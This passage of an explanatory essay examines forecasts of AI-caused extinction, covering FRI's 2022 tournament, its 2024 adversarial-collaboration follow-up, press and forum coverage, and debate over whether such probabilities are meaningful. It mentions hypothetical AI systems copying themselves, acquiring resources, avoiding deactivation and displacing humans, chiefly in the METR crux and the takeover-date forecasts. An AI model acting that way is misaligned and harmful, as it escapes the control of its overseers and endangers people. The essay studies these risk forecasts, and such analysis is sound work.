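Karger had hoped that the camps would make different predictions for 2024 and 2030, because readers could then see whose predictions came true and trust that camp more about 2100. But he found little disagreement about the next ten years. The participants' long-range forecasts depended on what Matthews called almost philosophical beliefs about how dangerous the world is, which a few years of news would probably not settle.

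Matthews nevertheless ended hopefully, saying that within eighteen months the 2024 questions would give readers a much better idea of which forecasters were accurate. If the camps had made similar forecasts, however, the scores were unlikely to show which was more accurate. In the story's last paragraph, Karger described a more modest hope of learning whether people who are accurate over two years are also accurate over eight.

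### Reasons Vox gave for doubting the forecasts

In the second half of the Vox story, Matthews considered whether to believe these numbers and came close to the view that nobody knows. He pointed out that the superforecasters' record covered questions that resolved within two years. They had also earned their title between 2011 and 2015, and FRI's researchers acknowledged that methods that worked then might not work as well at other times.

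He also argued that people may rate AI the most likely cause of extinction because they know least about it. Estimates of other dangers had fallen as knowledge grew, he wrote, so the estimate for AI would probably fall too. His own figures make this less convincing. AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, compared with 2% among experts in other fields. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%, compared with 0.19% among experts in other fields. In both cases the people who knew the subject best were more worried. That doesn't prove them right, since people who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that ignorance makes a danger look large.

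Matthews, who told readers that he identified as an effective altruist, also worried about groupthink. He wrote that 42% of respondents had been to an effective altruism meetup, but that figure applies only to the experts. The share of all participants was roughly a quarter. The error made the suspected bias seem common to both groups and hid one of the few measured differences between them that might help explain the gap.

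His most original argument came from the economists Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish. They reasoned that a world with human-level AI would probably be very rich. If people expected to be much richer soon, they would see less need to save, so governments and companies would have to offer higher interest to borrow from them. Interest rates in 2023 were not extraordinarily high, which suggested that investors did not expect human-level AI soon. Investors can also make far more money from being right than any forecasting tournament could pay.

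Matthews himself raised the objection that markets had failed to foresee the pandemic in December 2019. Another objection is that the argument is about when AI will arrive, while the tournament's participants disagreed mainly about what it would do. Both groups' median dates for highly capable AI were more than twenty years away, so investors who agreed with either group would have had little reason to expect a sudden change in 2023.

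Matthews also gave more space to the higher estimates than to the lower ones. He compared the chance of a catastrophe with the 17% chance of dying on the first pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. That is close to the experts' estimate of 20% but nearly twice the superforecasters' 9%.

The puzzle reading fits Matthews's story best of the three, because he offered causes with evidence, stated the time limit on the superforecasters' record and gave Karger the last word. But readers could have finished the story without learning that the people with the best forecasting record had put the risk of extinction from AI below half a percent.

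### Using the gap to argue that people worry too much

A search found no newspaper or magazine stories from 2023 that used the gap to call AI risk overblown. The clearest example of that argument was a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers were already worried about AI. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* gives the two medians and says that, according to Tetlock's earlier work, experts are not very good at predictions and superforecasters are significantly better. It concludes that "We should all revise our views on AI xrisk" (existential risk). The post gives the AI experts' median as 3.9%, which makes the gap about tenfold, but FRI's figure was 3%.

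Readers objected within days, and their replies cover most of the arguments a careful newspaper story could have used. One reply to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* disputes that superforecasters beat experts at all. The reader wrote that the study usually cited for this claim combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. The Good Judgment Project combined the forecasters' individual predictions with an algorithm designed to make the result as accurate as possible. The experts traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. That market had few traders, which can make prices unreliable. When both groups used prediction markets, they performed about equally well.

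If this is right, some of the superforecasters' advantage came from better arithmetic, which weakens the case for using their record to settle the disagreement in their favour. It doesn't affect the size of the gap in the 2022 tournament, because FRI took the median of each group.

Another reader knew of excellent forecasters who gave much higher estimates than 0.38%, including Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Someone replied that Tetlock had probably chosen his sample more carefully, which is fair, since anyone can find a few good forecasters who share their opinion. A third reader thought Samotsvety's record looked better than a typical superforecaster's, especially on AI. The example is a reason to write "the superforecasters in this tournament" rather than "the best forecasters", though it doesn't show that superforecasters in general are wrong.

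The readers also argued about motives. One said that people who work on AI safety have a large financial and social incentive to exaggerate the danger, because their jobs depend on it. Others replied that AI safety is a poor way to get rich, and that AI developers have just as clear an incentive to play the danger down. This kind of argument works equally well against either side, and for any other risk, so it can't show which side is biased. Some readers also doubted whether many of the tournament's AI experts worked on safety at all.

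A better version of the argument is that the two groups attract and keep different people. People who think AI is unlikely to kill anyone have little reason to become safety researchers, which would raise the experts' median estimate. A talented forecaster who becomes alarmed about AI may leave forecasting to work on the problem, which would lower the superforecasters' median. Both effects would widen the gap even if no one made a mistake or was dishonest.

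Personality is another possible cause. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that spending months in a forecasting tournament was a familiar hobby for superforecasters but a much stranger choice for experts. The experts who agreed to it might therefore be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The reader proposed checking this by giving participants a standard personality test.

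People can trust superforecasters and still take the danger seriously. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a personal blog post, preferred superforecasters to experts because of the superforecasters' record, but still found their estimates "troublingly high". The post correctly separates the risk from AI from the risk from all causes.

The post's arithmetic is less reliable. It gives the ratio between the estimates for a catastrophe caused by a biological weapon, 3% and 0.8%, as about 7 to 1, when it is less than 4 to 1. It also gives the experts' estimate of a catastrophe from any cause as 28.95%, while FRI's announcement gives 20%. But the post notes a difference that Matthews missed. For extinction caused by engineered pathogens, the experts gave 1% and the superforecasters 0.01%, a hundredfold gap that is far wider in proportion than the one over AI.

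### Whether to defer to the result

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote about the tournament in "The Extinction Tournament", an essay in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, which is popular among people interested in AI risk. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a page in an index of the newsletter's archive, dates the essay to 20 July 2023. Alexander called the results the month's big news in forecasting and said the tournament was supposed to produce consensus estimates of dangers such as climate change and nuclear war.

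The tournament produced no consensus. It also had no question about extinction from climate change. Matthews explained that the effects of climate change would be too slow to meet FRI's definition of a catastrophe, and that climate experts had told the researchers they thought such an extinction extremely unlikely.

Alexander was more interested in how someone who already disagreed with both groups should respond to the gap than in its size. He wrote that the study could have been "deliberately designed to make me sweat", because it combined experts with proven forecasters and he still didn't find the result convincing. One possible excuse for remaining unconvinced was that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, alongside many other questions, was too little time to absorb them. He had also already heard the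 superforecasters' reasons from other people and rejected them.

Alexander attributes the gap to what superforecasters didn't know, so his explanation belongs to the puzzle reading. It is also convenient for him, since he took the risk more seriously than they did. One reader replied that the basic argument for AI extinction is simple enough for a child to follow, so participants may have understood it and found it implausible. Participants' complaints about the quality of the debate lend Alexander's explanation some support, but both sides made them.

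Other readers discussed when it is reasonable to overrule experts. One suggested considering how much expertise they have, how hard the task is and how well they have done it before. A passenger should let the pilot land the plane, because pilots know how and nearly always succeed. But it is reasonable to ignore a professional stock-picker, who knows a lot about companies and still does no better than chance. Neither group in the tournament resembles the pilot, since nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. That is a reason to be less confident in any estimate, including one's own, but not a reason to prefer the lower or the higher number.

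Alexander also considered a compromise in which people act on the experts' and forecasters' estimates but keep their own private estimates unchanged, to avoid counting the same opinion twice. If everyone who read about the tournament adopted its medians, a later survey would find strong agreement that added no new information.

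## 2024: a follow-up study asks why the groups disagree

Alexander said he remained unconvinced because the tournament had given participants too little time to absorb the arguments about AI. FRI had already tested this in a smaller study, finished seven weeks before his essay appeared, in which people on both sides spent two months on AI alone. It released the results on 11 March 2024 and summarised them in a forum post, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*.

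An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator. They have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used this method in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* to test four explanations for the disagreement: too little engagement with the other side, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the distant future, and different worldviews.

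### Who took part, and how far they moved

FRI picked 11 "sceptics" from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

FRI recruited the 11 "concerned" participants separately, looking for people likely to put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the 11 had strong public records of short-range forecasting, so the study didn't neatly compare good forecasters with AI experts.

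The question had changed too. Participants estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe", which meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

From 1 April to 31 May 2023 the two groups argued in an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's position. FRI gave the sceptics extra reading on the case for concern and arranged three sessions where they could question specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The study therefore tested whether sceptics had missed the arguments for AI risk better than it tested whether concerned participants had missed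 the arguments against it.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, released shortly before the study began, by taking AI more seriously than they had expected. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so it is unknown how much of the small convergence came from the discussion.

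Some individuals were also closer together than the group medians were. By the end, the estimates of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were less than half a percentage point apart.

### Whether they had understood each other

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did, including that many separate things would have to go wrong and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics could likewise explain why the others worried about commercial pressure to be careless and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

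The sceptics also credited the other side with arguing that an unlikely disaster deserves great caution if it would be bad enough, though the other side rarely made this argument. It needed the argument less because it put the risk at 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had failed to engage. Karger went further in his podcast interview with Rodriguez, saying he thought the idea could be rejected. He said participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

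That may be too strong. A person can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and the researchers acknowledge that deeper understanding might take longer. Three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some participants still thought the other side was misunderstanding them. But the result seriously weakens Alexander's explanation, at least for these nine superforecasters.

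### Cruxes: what would change their minds by 2030

If the groups disagreed about the distant future because they expected different things in the next few years, events would gradually show who was right. FRI therefore looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's beliefs about the larger question. The answer to a good crux would bring the forecasts of two people who disagree closer together.

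The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. They also considered suggestions from FRI's "conditional trees" project, which had asked AI experts for questions of this kind. A conditional tree splits a long-range forecast at an earlier event and gives a separate probability for each branch. If *c* is the chance that the earlier event happens, *a* the chance of catastrophe if it does and *b* the chance if it doesn't, the overall chance of catastrophe is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. FRI asked participants for *c*, *a* and the overall chance, and calculated *b* from these.

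By this measure a crux needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a large effect on the forecast. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found certain dangerous abilities in AI models, but put the chance of such a finding at only 1%. Low forecasts also limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%.

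The best crux FRI found concerned those dangerous abilities. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The widely reported figure for how much this crux would narrow the disagreement comes from one pair of participants, whom FRI called Blake and Yael. The researchers ranked all 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant by how much the crux would narrow their disagreement, and Blake and Yael were the median pair.

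| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, initial forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

FRI combined the two figures in the last row into a single probability of about 22%, and used it to average the gaps in the two rows above. It reports an average of 21.48 points, which is 1.2 points, or about 5%, below the original 22.7. Computing that average directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 1.0. The results seem to differ because FRI measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applied the resulting percentage to the original gap.

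The figure is small partly because consistent forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to fall. If they did, they would have lowered them already. If the chance of a positive finding is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the average gap stays at 22.7 points. The gap shrinks in FRI's calculation only because Blake thinks a positive finding is less likely, which gives more weight to the outcome where Yael becomes less worried.

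The news could therefore change forecasts noticeably, despite the 5% figure. If evaluators find nothing by 2030, the gap between Yael's and Blake's forecasts will narrow by about 15%. If they find the abilities, it will widen by a third, because Yael's forecast will rise by far more than Blake's. In both cases, nearly all the change is in Yael's forecast.

### Whose opinion counts

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median estimate to at least 5%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates.

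The median sceptic wouldn't react to those researchers. One sceptic said, "They seem to think very differently to me", and added that it would depend on their reasons. Because the concerned would react strongly and the sceptics mostly wouldn't, the study's researchers calculated that this question would on average widen the disagreement by about 10% for the median pair.

Economic growth turned out to be a poor crux. Whether American growth averages at least 4% a year until 2030 would have made no difference to the median person in either group. FRI also asked about a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, which the concerned thought 43% likely and the sceptics 2%. Ten of the 22 participants would have taken such a year as a sign of greater danger, eight as a sign of less, and four as neither. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be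 dangerous, and others that people could control powerful AI. Reporters who treat an AI boom as evidence for one side would be assuming an interpretation that the participants disputed.

These results have several caveats. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the crux forecasts. FRI asked about one event at a time, so several surprises together might move people much further. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions, and Karger said he hadn't seen good data on this. Forecasts of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" are still hard to study, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them first among the open challenges for AI forecasting systems.

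### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed less when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
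| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The figures are medians, so those for the separate periods don't add up exactly to the totals. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole thousand years.

Much of this agreement comes from the wider range of harms rather than the longer period. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics', but its median for the broader list of harms by the same date was less than five times as high. The groups still disagreed widely on some narrower outcomes. The concerned group put the chance that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%.

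The two groups also disagreed about the risk of mass death, not just about whether a few people would survive in remote places. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned at 88%. They disagreed about when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

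The sceptics explained the four-century difference in several ways. Some thought important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, or that robots would lag far behind software. Others thought society might develop powerful AI but decide not to use it widely, perhaps because it cost too much. The median sceptic gave that outcome a 20% chance, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

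### Worldviews and the burden of proof

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about how the world works in general. As in the 2022 tournament, they argued over which side had to prove its case. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

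The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned group was willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for forecasting and wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things first. This helps explain why each group could describe the other's arguments without being persuaded by them.

In the interview, Karger said there was strong evidence for different worldviews, but that they were much harder to study with data. The evidence came largely from what participants wrote and said to one another. "Worldview" could become just a name for whatever disagreement remains after the other explanations fail. Karger suggested testing the worldview explanation by asking people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the cold war. If those who worry about AI also think humanity was lucky to survive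 the cold war, both beliefs may come from a general view of the world as fragile.

### How much 22 people can show

With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest answer. The concerned group's 20% is not an estimate of what AI experts in general believe. FRI recruited people who disagreed, so the size of the gap was built into the study. Comparing the study's 20% with the tournament's 3% would also compare different people's answers to different questions. The researchers say that only a few cruxes kept their places in the ranking once they allowed for chance, so most of the ranking is uncertain.

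Although the study was small, it shows that more discussion is not always enough to bring informed groups together. The participants had time, pay, moderators and a fairly good grasp of the opposing case, and they still disagreed enormously. People with less settled views might have changed their views more.

It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborators to keep their opinions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The lack of agreement about AI may therefore reflect how people handle disputes in general as much as anything specific to AI.

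### Vox explains the disagreement

Matthews (2024) covered the study in Vox on 13 March, two days after its release, under the headline *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* His 2023 article had explained a disagreement between the most and least worried participants in the tournament. The new study was designed to explain why the two sides disagreed, and he organised his 2024 article around its findings.

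He opened by admitting that he didn't know which side was right, then went through the possible causes of the disagreement. He reported that hours of discussion had hardly moved either group, and concluded that lack of information was not the main problem. He explained the METR crux correctly, including that a negative answer would reassure the pessimists. He also defined the catastrophe the participants were forecasting, and described the superforecasters' record as one of predicting events "in the near term", a limit that reporters often omit.

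Matthews gave most weight to worldviews and called them the most interesting source of division. He thought most people outside AI would find the claim that machines will kill everyone more extraordinary than the claim that humanity will survive, but he could see the pessimists' point. He compared superhuman AI to the arrival of an alien species and wrote that *Homo sapiens* had killed off *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, though researchers still debate why the Neanderthals disappeared.

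The article's emphasis on worldviews is defensible, since FRI's researchers also drew attention to them. But worldviews are the explanation with the least quantitative support, and the article describes the pessimists' worldview much more fully than the sceptics'. It never mentions the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments, which is probably the best reason to agree with the sceptics.

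Matthews also described the tournament's experts and superforecasters and then said that FRI had brought "the two groups" together. He didn't mention that the follow-up had only 22 participants, or that FRI had chosen them because they disagreed. A reader who remembered the tournament's 3% could easily have thought the same experts had become eight times as worried, but the 25% came from a different group answering a slightly different question. He also didn't mention that the forecasts were about ten months old by then.

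His account of the numbers has two smaller problems. He called 22.7 percentage points the "average gap" between optimists and pessimists, although it was the gap between Blake and Yael. He also wrote that the best crux "only reduced" the gap by 1.2 points, as if this had already happened, but that figure was a calculation about a question that might not have an answer until 2030.

Matthews wrote that the optimists, as he called the sceptics, thought human-level AI would take longer to build. Some sceptics did say so, but both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. They disagreed more about how soon such systems would take control of events, if they ever did. Matthews also left out the thousand-year forecasts, where the two groups came closest to agreeing about the danger. The sceptics' median forecast was a 30% chance that AI would do serious harm within a thousand years.

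Matthews ended his article with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who believed that philosophy makes progress partly by learning why its questions are so hard. Matthews wrote that he still didn't know how worried to be, but better understood why the question was difficult. Of the 2023 and 2024 press stories found in a search, his most clearly treats the gap between the groups as a puzzle to be explained. The evidence supported that reading, but it didn't favor worldviews over long-range expectations as the explanation as strongly as the article implied.

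A search found little other coverage of the study. One example is The Digital Speaker's *The AI Dispute*, a blog post that presents it as a clash between optimists and pessimists who seem as far apart as ever. The post attributes the split to different views of where AI is heading, but it opens by asking whether people are putting their future at risk by trusting machines or holding back progress because of "groundless fears". Few of the sceptics would have called the fears groundless. Many thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and one told the other participants that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

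## 2024: the argument that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to use

Matthews ended his March 2024 article still unsure how worried to be. That summer, two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that nobody, forecasters included, knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, is the fullest statement of this view. Columnists were still quoting it two years later, including Shendruk (2026) in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

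Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on extinction forecasts, not to forecasting extinction as research. They accept that a one-off event can in principle have a probability. But they think a government that restricts the open release of AI models owes the people affected a justification, and that a number with no method behind it can't provide one.

### Three ways to arrive at a probability

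Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. One is to count how often similar things have happened. Car insurers do this with past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for cars the choice might change the answer by only 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. They argue that none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

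Alexander, who takes the risk much more seriously than they do, had already shown that such comparisons settle little. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he wrote that the risk looks near 0% if AI is compared with about a hundred earlier major inventions, none of which killed humanity, but near 100% if it is compared with the more intelligent human species that each wiped out their predecessor.

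Another way to estimate the probability of a disaster is to model the process that would cause it. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't address whether people would lose control of it.

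That leaves subjective judgement, in which forecasters weigh what they know and give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts and found mostly speculation. An AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, for example, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They concluded that the forecasters' hunches were no more credible than anyone else's.

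### How the essay uses the gap

Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, so they consider its failure to produce agreement significant. They cite the spread within each group as well as the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1% or more, and the lowest quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor say the experts' 12% is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' near-zero figure.

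That comparison uses a high estimate from the AI experts, who were the more worried group, and a low estimate from the superforecasters. The opposite choice makes the superforecasters look more worried, since their high estimate of 1% is four times the experts' low estimate of 0.25%. The essay could have relied on the AI experts alone, whose answers differ by a factor of 48 even without the top and bottom quarters.

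The essay also leans toward the view that the risk is overblown. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who must use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters', and that even those may be vast overestimates. They suspect that selection raises both groups' estimates, since people worried about extinction may also be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That rule doesn't help anyone estimate the risk, though it may be a fair one for politics.

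### 0.4% against 3% over a hundred questions

A forecaster without a model or a reference class might still deserve trust because of an excellent record. Suppose two people try to build such a record by forecasting the same hundred rare, unrelated events. One gives every event a 0.4% chance and the other gives every event a 3% chance, which are close to the tournament's medians. On average, 0.4 of the events will happen if the first forecaster is right, and three will happen if the second is right.

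| Events that happen | Chance if the true probability is 0.4% | Chance if it is 3% | Who gets the better Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 4.8% | The 0.4% forecaster |
| One | 26.9% | 14.7% | The 0.4% forecaster |
| Two or more | 6.1% | 80.5% | The 3% forecaster |

The test would pick the right forecaster about 94% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Researchers can therefore check small probabilities if they have enough suitable questions. But the hundred events have to be unrelated. If they all depended on how fast AI improves, they would tend to happen together or not at all, and the test would be only as informative as one with far fewer unrelated questions.

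The intelligence tournament avoided events this unlikely, and adding some to a superforecaster's ordinary record wouldn't help much. If none of the hundred events happens, the 0.4% forecaster's total score is better by only 0.18. If two people forecast 70% and 60% on one ordinary question, their scores differ by 0.14 if the event happens and by 0.26 if it doesn't, so a single ordinary question can cancel out the difference from all hundred rare events.

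In a more extreme example, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. They calculate that proving the first forecaster better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

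These figures are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, the hundred million would fall to about 100,000 by a rough calculation, and about 1,000 of those questions would concern events less likely than 1%. The conclusion still holds, because that is far more than anyone's record contains.

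Tetlock's own team concedes much of this. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade". They wrote that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested at what point they stop helping. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues answered that expert judgement fails to reflect the risk of extreme events and that forecasting tournaments are unsuited to assessing it.

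This is the essay's best argument, and it most weakens stories that call the risk overblown because superforecasters put it at 0.38%. It also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own preference for the superforecasters' figures, which they support with research showing that trained forecasters beat specialists, but only on ordinary questions.

### Deciding without a number

The most direct reply came from Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and had worked at FRI before that. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too, but in words. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asked how large the increase would be and what range they meant. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on their essay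 in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a fuller answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They recommend measures that would help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so supporting these measures doesn't require a probability of extinction. But they also cautiously favour open releases of AI models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Accepting that trade-off makes sense only if such an AI is unlikely enough, or far enough away, so they have made an unstated judgement of probability.

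Hickman is therefore right about hard choices, but that doesn't show that the tournament's numbers are any good. A minister may have to judge how likely a disaster is and still learn little from people who have no evidence.

Other critics objected to treating uncertainty as evidence of safety. Alexander had made this argument in 2023 against the economist Tyler Cowen. He wrote that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would have no idea what it would do but would not conclude that it was harmless. In 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticized Narayanan and Kapoor for the same reason in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They compared the two to people who dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020 because predictions of a pandemic relied on unproven assumptions.

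One disaster that people wrongly dismissed doesn't show how often such warnings are right, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. The charge is also only partly fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should do something. It applies better to their firm opposition to restricting AI development, and fully to any newspaper story that tells readers to relax because the experts disagree.

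*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that deep disagreement among experts is a sign of an immature field, which is worrying when companies are already building powerful machines. It acknowledges that the disagreement doesn't prove the book's case that AI would kill everyone. Disagreement isn't evidence of danger, because researchers in an immature field could be overestimating a danger as easily as underestimating it.

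Critics also pointed out that governments rely on subjective estimates all the time. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give the examples of raising the minimum wage, cutting nuclear stockpiles and negotiating a trade deal with China. Forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. According to the AI Futures Project, the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%, and two teams of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one.

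Hickman's best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasts of a unique event can be useful when evidence is arriving and the outcome is known within weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a forecast for 2100, which may be below 1%, can be useful. The nuclear comparison is closer, but it may only mean that officials should be wary of those numbers too.

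### Imprecise or uninformative

Stories about the gap often treat two claims as one. The first is that the estimates are imprecise, so the true risk could be much higher or lower. The second is that they carry no information, so hearing them is no reason to change one's mind. A doctor who gives a patient between six months and five years to live is being imprecise, but the patient has still learned something.

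The gap supports the first claim, that a figure like 0.38% looks more exact than it is, because medians differ eightfold and experts in the same field differ far more. But the gap doesn't show that the numbers carry no information, since two well-informed groups might disagree because they had seen different evidence. To prove that a number carries no information, a critic has to show that the people who gave it had nothing to base it on, or that their answers change for irrelevant reasons.

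FRI found such a change among members of the public, whose estimates fell sharply once they saw the odds of other rare events. Their first answers evidently carried very little information. No published result shows superforecasters or AI experts changing their answers that much, but nobody has shown that either group's answers are accurate.

Imprecise estimates can still guide a decision. For example, if a safety measure is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, both medians justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero, so even that measure might not be worthwhile.

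A probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) notes that 50% is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a process one knows nothing about. He thinks people can simply ask how much someone knows. Newspaper readers can't ask the forecaster, so a reporter who prints a 3% estimate has to tell them how much the forecaster knows.

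In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their report on the 2023 survey with the 5% median, Grace, Stewart and colleagues had already given a similar warning about their own numbers. They cautioned that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly and that the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed had no known skill at forecasting. Small changes in wording also had large effects on the answers. Researchers asked how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by fixed years gave answers that put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those asked when the chance would reach fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

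*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists experts' lack of a track record on human-level AI as an obstacle to judging their forecasts. But Grace and colleagues also wrote that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses. Shendruk quoted their warning about accuracy without these points, which makes it sound like an admission that the numbers are worthless.

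## 2025: the first forecasts are scored

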